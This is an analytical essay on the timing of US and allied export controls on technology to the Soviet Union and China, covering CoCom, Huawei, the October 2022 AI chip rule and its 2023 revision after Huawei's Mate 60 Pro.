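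The best Cold War evidence for a reactive restriction comes from the early 1980s. In 1982 a deputy director of the CIA said that the Soviet Union had obtained about 75 percent of its militarily significant Western technology through its intelligence services. The Reagan administration began reviewing the embargo that year. The Defense Department later estimated that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

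Officials disagreed about the size of the lead, however. In 1978 the director of the Defense Department's export control effort said that controls had contributed to a lead of two to five years in electronics, far below the department's later figure for the same decade. If the government could not measure the gap to within several years, it is hard to believe that a precise change in the gap set the date of a new rule. Theft also showed that the controls were leaky, and alarm over this could have prompted the review even without any fear of Soviet chips.

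In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had quieter propellers than ever before. Investigators traced them to computer-controlled milling machines from Toshiba, in Japan, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company. Toshiba had refused such sales until it learned that French firms were selling the Soviet Union similar equipment. The propellers were a real military gain, but CoCom rules already prohibited selling the machines, so the remedy was better enforcement. According to Lind and Mastanduno, frustration over enforcement led Washington to apply its controls to companies in allied countries, which caused crises in its alliances.

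CoCom loosened its controls soon afterwards. It cut its list of controlled civilian technologies by a third, and a year later it halved what was left, according to Tech Monitor, leaving about a third of the original. The Soviet Union could now buy minicomputers and workstations. It still had its quiet submarines, but its hold on Eastern Europe had weakened and Western governments feared it less.

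### Lessons from CoCom

Lind and Mastanduno conclude from this history that a control list meant to be short will grow, that the target will obtain much of the forbidden technology anyway, and that the controls will set allies against each other.

One account gives three reasons why export control lists grow. Civilian and military industry are hard to separate, presidents use controls to punish unrelated behaviour, and legislators compete to look tough. None of these requires the rival to have gained anything, which weakens the idea that a rival's gains trigger restrictions. In a recent example, Washington added six Chinese aerospace firms to the Entity List after a Chinese balloon flew over the United States in 2023. But the lists did not grow steadily under CoCom. The CIA described a loosening trend up to 1979, and the allies cut the lists heavily at the end of the Cold War. The claim that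 the lists grow fits the years of high tension better than the whole period.

The leaks give the capability explanation some support. By the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB agents were stealing foreign technology, and each success gave American officials a reason to tighten controls. Yet Soviet industry used the technology poorly. For example, managers at one chemical plant made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to read "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise". Quarrels among allies affect timing more directly, because a government that needs its partners' consent often acts late. Trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so their consent to controls on China is harder to get.

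Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) took a similar view of Soviet weakness in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, a study from Stanford's Hoover Institution. The United States eased its controls in 1969 and tightened them ten years later, and the Soviet Union never caught up. Levin, Hsu and Cho blame central planning, dependence on imports and poor exchange between laboratories and factories. If the gap lasted through both policy changes, its existence alone cannot explain them. They say less about whether a narrowing gap does, because they mainly asked what the controls achieved.

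Controls could also change the rival's behaviour. In *Minding the Gap*, a thesis on the 1960s, Cappiello (2010) concludes that Western controls responded to economic and political change and that Soviet technology policy shifted in response to the controls. An earlier restriction might therefore have contributed to a later Soviet advance, which makes it harder to tell cause from effect.

Levin and colleagues expected some of the Soviet problems to hold China back too. In 1996 private firms carried out only 27 percent of Chinese research and development, against about 80 percent in the United States, Japan and South Korea. Lind and Mastanduno disagree, pointing to China's 80 percent share of the world's solar cell exports and lithium-ion batteries. Huawei's 2023 phone chip also supports their view. China is a harder case than the Soviet Union for officials deciding when to restrict exports,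 because it makes gains more often and can build on what it obtains.

### China, from partner to rival

For decades, export controls on China changed with its military relations with the United States. After China entered the Korean War, the United States and its allies imposed a stricter embargo on it than on the Soviet Union, though the Soviet Union was the stronger military power. The allies began applying the same restrictions to both countries in 1958, but the United States kept its sweeping restrictions on China until 1971. In the 1980s, American officials wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and they sold it radar, torpedoes and equipment for making artillery shells. Kot notes that they did not need to separate civilian from military buyers, because they were openly helping China's military.

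That changed after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, the Soviet collapse and the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96. American officials began to worry about Chinese military modernisation but kept loosening controls on civilian trade. The "Run Faster" coalition argued that other countries would sell whatever American firms withheld, and that lost sales would weaken the industry the American military depended on. As a compromise, the government treated buyers differently, as in the computer ceilings of 1996. In 2007 the Commerce Department reaffirmed the policy and let approved civilian buyers receive certain goods without individual licences. Most of the controlled goods that went to China in 2020 still needed no licence.

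Over this long period, a rival grew stronger while the main seller kept loosening its export controls. On the distinguishability account, officials tolerated the growth as long as they thought they could tell who was buying. According to Levin and colleagues, the number of export restrictions stayed roughly level from 2000 to 2012 and then more than doubled.

### The supercomputer refusal of 2015

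China's Tianhe-2 became the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2013, running on processors from the American company Intel. In 2015 the Obama administration restricted sales of advanced processors to several research sites associated with the machine (Hwang 2018, *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*). BIS said it believed the machines were being used for work on nuclear explosives. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision in April 2015.

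The order of events fits a restriction made in reaction to China's progress. China had shown that it could build a leading machine, but it still depended on American parts, so refusing to supply them could hurt. There is also evidence that rivalry lay behind the stated reason. In the same year, President Obama ordered a national effort to "preserve [the US] leadership role" in high-performance computing, and government experts warned at a 2016 meeting that the US could lose that role.

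Reaching first place was not enough to trigger a control. Tianhe-1A led the same ranking in November 2010, also with American chips, and no comparable refusal followed for more than four years. The later machine's success may have mattered more because it lasted, or because officials had learned more about what the machines were for.

Despite the refusal, the National University of Defense Technology, which built Tianhe-2, obtained Intel processors. Gregory Allen, an industry analyst, called the ban "completely ineffective" against indirect sales through shell companies.

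Washington was also blocking Chinese purchases of chip companies. In 2014, Beijing had published a plan to lead the industry by 2030, backed by $100–150 billion in funding, and Chinese buyers soon pursued firms abroad. The United States blocked the sale of the American business of Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment, in 2016 and the sale of Lattice, an American chip designer, in 2017. These decisions were anticipatory, because they kept China from acquiring capabilities it did not yet have.

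### Huawei in 2019 and 2020

The Trump administration added Huawei, by then a leading supplier of equipment for 5G mobile networks, to the Entity List in May 2019. The government mainly cited violations of American sanctions on Iran. Kot writes that the government also wanted concessions from China in trade talks, and Lind and Mastanduno stress its campaign to keep Huawei out of foreign 5G networks.

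Suspicion of Huawei long predated its listing in May 2019. In 2012 a committee of the House of Representatives found that the company had not given clear answers about its ties to the Chinese government and military. Huawei's strength in 5G helps explain why Washington chose it over a weaker firm, but that strength had grown over years and does not explain the timing. The sanctions case and the trade talks are more likely triggers. They are hard to separate because a legal case that is ready to use is also a useful threat in a negotiation.

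After the listing, Huawei could still design its own advanced chips and pay foreign foundries, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to make them. The foundries used American tools, but their finished chips did not automatically count as American exports. In 2020 the US government extended the foreign direct product rule to close this route. The last extension that year, in August, barred manufacturers anywhere from supplying Huawei with chips made using American technology unless they had a licence. The government's stated reasons, quoted by Levin and colleagues, included "deceptive and obstructive acts designed to evade U.S. law".

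The August rule came 15 months after the listing. Huawei was then strong in chip design but could not manufacture its chips, and no Chinese foundry could quickly replace TSMC, so restricting Huawei's access to foundries was most useful at that point. The content of the new rule suggests that a gap in the 2019 measure prompted it. If so, it resembles the October 2023 revision, in which BIS also repaired its own earlier rule. Huawei responded in part by building 5G base stations with older 28-nanometre chips.

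The listing also set a precedent, and by 2025 the number of Chinese organisations on the Entity List had grown almost sixfold. Kot finds that officials most often cited diversion of technology to military use as the reason. But a listed company can dissolve and reappear under another name, and American officials say that a shell company can take only days to set up. Listing firms one at a time could not keep up, which gave the government a reason to restrict exports to the whole country in October 2022.

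## The October 2022 controls on AI chips

On 7 October 2022 BIS moved from restricting individual Chinese buyers to restricting the whole country. Its new rule required a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips or the machines that make advanced chips. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese plants produce advanced chips. BIS said it would deny licences for Chinese-owned buyers by default.

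The fullest public account of the decision is *Walling Off China* (2025) by The Wire China, an online magazine about China's economy. The magazine interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, some of whom had helped to make the policy. Many spoke anonymously. Chivvis and Hsia (2026), who drew on interviews with 33 former officials for *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy*, warn of the "self-descriptions, and perhaps self-aggrandizements" such witnesses offer. Dated public documents provide a partial check on these accounts.

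### The officials and their plan

The first Trump administration had put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List and pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling China its most advanced machines. Chris McGuire was then leading research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. He told The Wire China that he and his colleagues saw a chokepoint in the chip supply chain and thought the Huawei rules gave the government a legal way to use it. In 2021 the commission recommended controls on China. Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, researchers at a Georgetown University think tank, had also called for tighter control of chips and chipmaking tools.

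These proposals rested on the belief that more computing power yields better AI. Buchanan's *The AI Triad* (2020) described modern AI as the product of computing power, algorithms and data. In the same year, researchers at OpenAI reported that the errors of language models fell along a smooth curve as developers increased computing power, data and parameters together. If that trend continued, the developer with the most chips could expect to build the best models. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical goods from a few suppliers, so a government has some hope of withholding them. People who accepted this argument had a reason to restrict chips before a rival had built an impressive model.

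By 2021 Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan and McGuire had joined the Biden administration. Work on controls for chipmaking tools had started during the presidential transition. With backing from national security adviser Jake Sullivan, they extended the plan to AI chips and used the foreign direct product rule to cover chips made abroad. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the controls who won the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. President Biden told his team to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China, but he asked for narrow controls and told them to "use a scalpel" in designing them.

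At a Christmas party in 2021, as Russian troops massed on Ukraine's border, Sullivan asked why the United States shouldn't do to Russia what it was planning to do to China, according to two people familiar with the matter. His question suggests that the plan for China already existed. The United States used the foreign direct product rule against Russia the following February. Biden had approved the controls on China by early 2022, at least half a year before they were issued in October.

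### The letters to Nvidia and AMD

During those months American officials were trying to persuade Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies sell competing chipmaking tools, to impose similar controls. The talks moved slowly. Nvidia was preparing to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it.

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the A100, its leading chip at the time, or the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* quotes the company's filing to the American stock market regulator. The requirement took effect immediately and also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. The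 government said it was addressing the risk that Chinese or Russian military users would obtain the chips. Nvidia said it had no customers in Russia.

AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, received a similar order. *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (McGregor, 2022) reported that AMD had to stop sending its MI250 chip to China but could keep selling the older MI100.

BIS notified Nvidia through an is-informed letter, an instrument it rarely used at the time, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters Newsletter September 2022* (2022). The choice makes sense if BIS wanted to act before the H100's release. The letter stopped sales eight weeks before the chip controls in the October rule took effect on 21 October.

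The requirement was also expensive for Nvidia, which had included about $400 million of potentially affected Chinese sales in a recent forecast. Nvidia warned that the requirement could also delay the H100, because some of the chip's development took place in China. China provided 21 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2022, so the government was overriding a firm with a great deal to lose. That counts against the view that a state restricts exports only once its exporters have little at stake, though the limits BIS chose left Nvidia a way to keep selling.

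### Sullivan's speech

On 16 September, three weeks after the letters, Sullivan publicly explained the new policy. American export controls had followed what he called a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies. He said this approach no longer suited the times, and that the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in the fields he considered foundational, including advanced chips.

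In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) described a competitor determined to overtake the United States and willing to spend almost without limit, but he cited no new Chinese chip or model. He named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the most important fields. He also said that export controls had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and concluded that such controls could harm an adversary as well as keep goods from it.

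Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), a law firm's note, treats the speech as a preview of the October rules. The speech documents a change of aim, but it cannot have prompted the rules, because Biden had approved the controls months earlier and Nvidia had already received its letter. Previously, a Chinese advance was a reason to adjust the limit, usually upwards, whereas the new aim gave the United States reason to restrict the best chips whether or not China had advanced.

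### The numbers in the rule

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security released on 7 October required a licence for a chip that met two conditions at once. The first concerned processing performance:

$$\text{bit length} \times \text{TOPS} \ge 4{,}800 ,$$

where TOPS is the number of operations per second, in trillions. The scale is the same as that of the later TPP measure. BIS gave the example of a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Either comes to exactly 4,800.

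The second condition was that the chip could exchange data with other chips, not counting memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Developers train a large model by splitting the work among thousands of chips, which must keep passing results to one another. A chip that is waiting for data does no useful work, so a slow connection can waste a fast processor. Nvidia's published specifications show where the two limits fell:

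| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Bit length × TOPS | Chip-to-chip speed (GB/s) | Licence needed for China in October 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| H100 | about 1,000 | about 16,000 | 900 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H800 | about 1,000 | about 16,000 | 400 | No |

The A100 exceeds the performance limit by 4 percent and meets the connection limit exactly. BIS evidently based the limits on this existing American product, and the wording of the August letter shows that it had chosen the A100 as its reference point by then. Neither limit measures anything China had achieved. AMD could keep selling the MI100 because that chip performs about 185 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 3,000, below the performance limit.

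The rule restricted only chips that reached its thresholds for both processing speed and connection speed, so Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the connection alone. Nvidia announced the A800 in early November 2022 and later sold the H800, which had the H100's processing speed. BIS closed this gap in 2023.

The rule also covered any supercomputer in China that fit within 41,600 cubic feet and had a peak speed of at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) on 64-bit numbers or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers. Exporters needed a licence for many goods, including ordinary chips, if they knew the goods were for such a machine. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, among them the university that built Tianhe-2.

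Exporters needed a licence from BIS for anything under American jurisdiction that they knew would go to a plant in China making any of three kinds of chip: logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, or with modern non-planar transistors; DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18 nanometres or below; and flash storage chips with 128 layers or more. BIS reviewed applications case by case for plants owned by companies based in the United States or certain friendly countries.

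The controls took effect in stages, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The controls on chipmaking equipment applied immediately, the limits on US persons supporting chipmaking in China five days later, and the controls on AI chips and supercomputers after two weeks. BIS expected about 1,700 more licence applications a year, 1,600 of them for chips.

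### Barring Americans from Chinese chip plants

The control on people covered "US persons", a legal category that includes American citizens, permanent residents and companies. From 12 October they needed a licence to ship goods to an advanced Chinese chip plant, to help someone else ship them, or to service equipment there, including foreign equipment.

Before the October 2022 controls, a US person generally broke the law only by knowingly contributing to a forbidden use, such as a missile programme. BIS argued that China's military-civil fusion "makes it more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses", so it required a licence even if the person could not find out what the chips were for. This matches Kot's argument about distinguishability.

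ASML and Naura, a Beijing maker of chip equipment, took US persons off servicing and research soon after the controls were announced, according to *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022). Rasser was then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Wolf had run export administration at the Commerce Department until 2017. They credit much of China's technical progress to foreign-born scientists, engineers and executives who count as US persons. Advanced machines need constant maintenance, so withdrawing the people who service them can disrupt lines that are already running, while a ban on new machines affects production only when a plant wants to expand.

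BIS expected only about five licence applications a year for this kind of work at advanced plants, which suggests it expected people to leave rather than apply. Engineers at Tokyo Electron in Japan or ASM International in the Netherlands could still do the work if they held no American passport or residence permit. Rasser and Wolf doubted that allied governments would use their own laws to stop them.

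### The 2020 limit on Chinese graduate students

The United States had restricted the movement of skilled people before. President Trump's Proclamation 10043, of 29 May 2020, barred Chinese citizens from entering on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research if they had past or present ties to organisations that supported military-civil fusion. Undergraduates were exempt. The stated reason was that Chinese authorities used some students, mostly postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers, as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property".

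The proclamation kept Chinese researchers from learning in American laboratories, whereas the 2022 control on people kept Americans from working in Chinese factories. The government intended both to stop know-how from reaching the Chinese military, and it did not point to a new Chinese breakthrough in either case. Trump announced the proclamation in the same speech as measures over Hong Kong and the World Health Organization, so the breakdown in relations during the pandemic explains its timing better than any Chinese scientific gain.

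The Biden administration kept the proclamation, but taking such measures far would make it harder to attract foreign scientists. In his speech, Sullivan called the ability to attract the world's best scientists an advantage that was "ours to lose", and he described steps to make immigration easier for them. A government that wants foreign talent therefore has less freedom to restrict people than to restrict chips.

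### Which events could have set the date

BIS tied the October rule to military uses of computing, saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens and China's stated intention to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its evidence included its earlier listings of four organisations in 2015 over supercomputers believed to serve nuclear work, five in 2019, and seven in April 2021, including the chip designer Phytium. An American intelligence assessment from the same month predicted that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

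The newest of these items was 18 months old when the rule came out. They may well have persuaded officials that a control was justified, but they can't explain why it came in October 2022. The published reasons do not mention any Chinese AI model. Public excitement about chatbots also played no part, because OpenAI released ChatGPT almost eight weeks after the rule.

In October 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that China had tested a nuclear-capable hypersonic weapon that summer. The tests came after work on the controls had started but before Biden approved them, so they could have helped to persuade him. Rasser and Wolf mention press reports of "alarming developments" in China's nuclear and hypersonic programmes as background, but do not name a test. BIS referred to hypersonic weapons only in general terms.

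SMIC's 7-nanometre chip is the strongest candidate for an event that prompted the October controls. In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, reported that SMIC had made the chip for a bitcoin-mining machine. The chip was simple, but SMIC had made it without ASML's most advanced machines. When BIS listed SMIC in December 2020, it said it would presumptively deny export licences for equipment needed only for chips at 10 nanometres or below. The new chip was evidence that listing the company had not been enough, and the October rule restricted such equipment for every advanced plant in China.

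Biden had approved the controls months before TechInsights published its report on SMIC's chip, so the report cannot have started the process, though it may have hurried the release or affected details. BIS was still editing the text after 15 August, because the preamble cites a rule of that date, but the text does not mention the chip. This omission is weak evidence that the chip was unimportant, since an agency has little wish to advertise that its earlier restriction failed. Officials may also have known about the chip from intelligence before the report came out. Even so, the report was not needed to justify a limit at 14 nanometres, because SMIC had been making chips at that level since 2019.

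Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 August 2022, and China responded with missile launches and large exercises around the island. Nvidia received its letter 24 days after the visit. A former official told The Wire China that the exercises created an "enabling environment" and made steps already under way more urgent, but that the controls were not a direct response to them. The dates fit that account, because BIS could have written the letters after the exercises began but would not have had time to develop the whole policy.

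| Event | Did officials cite it? | What the dates allow |
|---|---|---|
| Military use of supercomputers, 2015–2021 | Yes, in the rule | A reason for the controls, but too old to fix the date |
| Hypersonic tests, summer 2021 | Only hypersonic weapons in general | An influence on Biden's approval, not the start of the work |
| SMIC's 7-nanometre chip, reported July 2022 | No | Added urgency or changes of detail |
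| Chinese exercises around Taiwan, August 2022 | Yes, in later interviews, as adding urgency | An influence on the letters and the final weeks |
| Unfinished talks with allies, 2021–2022 | Yes, the head of BIS did | Months of delay, then a decision to go alone |
| Full production of the H100, autumn 2022 | Yes, in later interviews | A deadline that fits the date of the letters |

The rule's docket number, 220930–0204, appears to include the date 30 September. If so, the text was docketed a week before its release, and events in the first days of October could not have prompted it either.

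### Acting before the H100

Two months after the rule, Rasser and Wolf attributed its timing mainly to the H100, a large improvement on the A100. If the government had waited, Chinese developers could have bought the new chip. Rasser and Wolf were writing as outsiders, but officials later gave The Wire China the same reason.

Critics argued that the United States would have more leverage if it imposed the controls later. The computing power used in the final training run of a leading model was doubling about every ten months, according to a figure Rasser and Wolf cite. At that rate it would grow more than fivefold in two years, so a developer cut off in 2024 would suffer more than one cut off in 2022. Rasser and Wolf replied that it is difficult to forecast a rival's technology, especially when the rival hides its progress. The leverage would also shrink if researchers found methods that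 need less computing power or if Chinese developers rented computing power abroad.

The rule did not stop Chinese companies from renting the chips. Rasser and Wolf's stronger argument, which they make only briefly, is that the new chips were about to become available. Chips keep working for years, so two more years of sales would have given China a stock of H100s that no later rule could take back.

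The other objection was that controls would push China to build its own industry. Rasser and Wolf thought China would struggle to do so, because it had missed the targets it set in 2015 and its chip sector suffered from corruption. This answer weakens their case for urgency, because if China could not replace American technology soon, the chokepoint would last and the government could wait. The officials' argument is more consistent. They wanted to act while China's chipmaking was still constrained, which implies that they expected the constraint to weaken.

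The same reasoning was less convincing for chipmaking tools. Tokyo Electron and ASM International could make substitutes for some American machines within months, so without Japanese and Dutch controls China might have obtained equivalents as early as 2023. This was a reason to wait for the allies. The Dutch government had already blocked the most advanced lithography machines but disagreed with Washington about a limit at 14 or 16 nanometres. Japan had no incentive to act without the Netherlands.

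Explaining the decision that month, Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, called the rule a "down payment" that showed the allies the United States had "skin in the game", and added, "We had the rule ready and we decided to execute it." By the end of January 2023 both governments had agreed to follow. Accepting the losses first may have made the American request more credible. The stalled talks help explain why the United States acted alone, but they didn't fail at any single moment, so they don't explain why it acted in October rather than July.

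The controls on AI chips were mostly preemptive. The US government restricted the H100 before Chinese developers could import it and build with it, and China had no domestic equivalent. It also restricted the A100, which Chinese customers were already buying. The controls on chipmaking were meant to keep China from making advanced AI chips in quantity, which it could not yet do, but they also applied to production lines that SMIC already had. Rasser and Wolf describe the aim as freezing Chinese capabilities and then degrading them.

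The evidence best supports Nvidia's H100 chip, an American advance, as the trigger for the August letters. If Nvidia had scheduled the chip for 2024, the controls might well have come later, even with the same officials, the same theory of AI and the same approval from Biden.

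## The 2023 and 2024 revisions and Huawei's 7-nanometre phone chip

Nvidia kept selling AI chips to China after October 2022 by slowing the links between them. Its A800 was an A100 with the chip-to-chip speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Express Tribune reported that one server maker offered the A800 in a machine it had earlier promoted with the A100. Nvidia said buyers could not reprogram the chip to exceed the limit, and that production had begun in the third quarter of 2022. If Nvidia meant the calendar quarter, the A800 was in production before BIS released the October rule. That is possible, because Nvidia already knew from the letter of 26 August which two features it had to limit. In early 2023 the company altered the H100 in the same way and sold it as the H800.

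Both chips were legal, but Commerce Secretary Raimondo said in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip to stay within the export limits and it still let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." BIS had taken about eleven months to restrict the A800.

### One chip under both rules

The A800 had a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992, above the 2022 rule's limit of 4,800, and fell outside that rule only because of its slower links. The rule of 17 October 2023 dropped the connection-speed test and required a licence for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, so the A800 now needed one.

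The limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, stops a designer from avoiding the licence requirement just by trimming a chip's speed. Suppose Nvidia had slowed the A800 to a TPP of 4,700. On a chip of 750 square millimetres, the density would be 6.27, above the limit of 5.92, and the chip would still need a licence. On a chip of 800 square millimetres, the density would be 5.88, and the seller would have to notify BIS. The government would then have 25 days to let the sale proceed or demand a licence application.

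| Data-centre chip | TPP | Chip-to-chip speed (GB/s) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not needed | No licence | Licence |
| Invented chip, 750 mm² | 4,700 | 400 | 6.27 | No licence | Licence |
| Invented chip, 800 mm² | 4,700 | 400 | 5.88 | No licence | Notification |

To also escape the notification requirement, a chip this fast would need a density below 1.6, which means an area of more than 2,900 square millimetres. Lithography machines cannot print a single chip anywhere near that size. A designer who wanted to sell to Chinese data centres without asking BIS therefore had to make a much slower chip.

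CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* attributes the gap in the 2022 controls to two misjudgements. BIS underestimated how much a developer could do with many weaker chips, and it put too much weight on connection speed, which sellers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. Both mistakes concerned what American companies could sell, so BIS had reason to correct them even without a new Chinese achievement.

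The package also required any company headquartered in China to have a licence to buy the restricted chips anywhere in the world, because Chinese firms had been getting around the controls by buying through foreign subsidiaries. BIS also put two Chinese developers of advanced computing chips and their subsidiaries on the Entity List, 13 organisations in all, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). These listings come closest to a response to Chinese progress, because the firms were designing substitutes for Nvidia's products.

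### The Mate 60 Pro

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, seven weeks before the new rule and while Raimondo was visiting China. With it, Huawei returned to 5G handsets after American controls had cut its annual sales from 240 million phones in 2019 to a forecast 30 million in 2023. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the main processor, and SMIC made it at 7 nanometres, well beyond the level at which American officials had hoped to stop Chinese chipmaking.

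One member of Congress responded by calling for an end to all American technology exports to Huawei and SMIC, Semafor reported. On 14 September ten Republicans, including the chairs of four House committees, wrote to BIS about the chip, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Leads House Chairs Urging Action Against Huawei and SMIC* (2023). Raimondo told Congress that month that she had been "upset" but had no evidence that China could make such chips at scale, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Upset’ Raimondo reassures Congress that China cannot build advanced chips ‘at scale’*. By 4 October she was calling the reports "incredibly disturbing" and asking for "different tools" to enforce the controls (Lim's *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei’s new phone* (2023) covers the hearing). Republican chairmen then asked for a classified briefing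 on what had changed her mind.

Judging by its drafting history, the tougher 2023 rule was not a clear case of a reactive restriction, although it came seven weeks after Huawei's 7-nanometre phone chip appeared and alarmed Congress.

### Plans that predate the phone

On 28 June, two months before the launch, Bloomberg Law's *US Is Planning New AI Chip Export Controls Aimed at Nvidia* (2023) reported that the Commerce Department expected to issue the AI chip rule in July and was aiming partly at the A800. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that demand elsewhere was so strong that such a rule would have no material effect on the company's earnings, although China supplied 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. This suggested that Nvidia, the main exporter, could absorb the loss, at least in the short run.

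Officials were also planning to tighten limits on SMIC's access to chipmaking tools before they saw Huawei's phone. Reuters' *US, Dutch set to hit China's chipmakers with one-two punch* (2023) described a rule, expected by late July, that would block equipment for about six Chinese plants, one of them run by SMIC.

Diplomacy explains much of the delay from July to October. Freifeld and Alper (2023), in *US warned China to expect updated export curbs in October*, quoted an American official as saying that the administration had chosen a date near the first anniversary of the 2022 rule, partly "to establish a clear cadence". Officials also feared that new controls just before a November summit in San Francisco would keep Xi Jinping away. They had warned Beijing in advance. The quoted official had a motive to present the rule as routine, but the June reports independently support the account.

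The White House budget office, which reviews rules before release, posted the chipmaking rule on 4 October, the day Raimondo testified. It received the AI chip rule on 10 October, according to Greek City Times. According to VOA, former officials said export rules generally reach this stage only after the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments have agreed on the text.

One feature of the rule did change over the summer. In June, sources expected the AI chip controls to rest on chip-to-chip transfer rates, Asia Financial reported, but in October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abandoned that measure. The phone is a poor explanation, because a phone processor has nothing to do with how thousands of data-centre chips exchange results. BIS had been working on the limits with its industry advisory committees. In the rule's security rationale, it cited the near-equivalent chips,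 purchases through foreign subsidiaries and Chinese use of data centres abroad, but did not mention the phone.

### Changes after the phone

The phone's clearest effect came through letters, which were faster than revising the rules. In late 2023 the Commerce Department sent dozens of them to American suppliers of SMIC's most advanced plant, suspending their permission to sell to it. Sources in a report carried by The Japan Times (2024) linked the action to the chip in the Mate 60 Pro. Many suppliers had already stopped selling to the plant, but the letters still halted shipments worth millions of dollars.

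Even here, the phone may only have sped up action that was already planned. The June plan had covered an SMIC plant, and BIS's summary of the October package mentions no list of plants. The letters did at one site part of what officials had wanted to do at about six. The Commerce Department later used the same method against Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, ordering equipment companies to halt some shipments to two plants that officials believed might make China's most advanced chips (The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*). Such letters can follow news within weeks, and they are the type of restriction most likely to be visibly triggered by a rival's gain.

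The phone was also weaker evidence of a new capability than the alarm over it suggested. SMIC had sold simpler 7-nanometre chips by July 2022 and had been developing the improved process used for Huawei since at least early 2020, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. SMIC needed practice more than new machines, since it could make up for the lack of ASML's most advanced equipment by using older lithography machines to print each fine pattern in several passes, a technique called multipatterning. TSMC had also reached mass production at 7 nanometres without the advanced machines by 2018.

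American licensing had helped SMIC make the chip. From December 2020 BIS refused SMIC only equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nanometres or below, but chipmakers can use more than 90 percent of some equipment at both 14 and 10 nanometres. Between November 2020 and April 2021 the Commerce Department approved 188 licences to supply SMIC, worth nearly $42 billion. Fortune (2024) reported that SMIC had made the phone's chip with American and Dutch machines. The phone therefore revealed a gap in the controls as well as SMIC's ability to make the chip, and the suspension letters addressed that gap.

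Not all officials saw the chip as a sign that the controls had failed. Thea Kendler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that it performed worse than what Huawei had "years ago", and took this as proof that the controls were slowing China (reported in van Gerven, *Official*). Huawei had sold phones with 7-nanometre chips made by TSMC in 2018. If a government can interpret the same gain as success or failure, the gain alone does not determine its response.

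### What moved the Netherlands and Japan

The most consequential allied restriction, on ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, came years before the phone. The machines print the finest patterns, and around 2019 ASML was ready to ship them to China. SMIC planned to develop its manufacturing process with European laboratories. The first Trump administration pressed the Dutch government and reportedly reached an informal understanding with it in early 2020. The machines were already on the Wassenaar list, so the Dutch could withhold the licence without a new rule.

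American pressure was essential to the timing of the Dutch refusal, but a Dutch government document published later shows that the country's Ministry of Defence also strongly supported limiting the exports. China had no comparable machine and SMIC had only just reached 14 nanometres, so the refusal was preventive, keeping SMIC from acquiring equipment it could not build.

In 2023 the Dutch government extended its export controls to ASML's most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the NXT:2000i and above, with effect from 1 September. Japan's controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment had taken effect on 23 July. Both governments had settled these policies before Huawei's Mate 60 Pro went on sale, so the phone cannot have influenced them.

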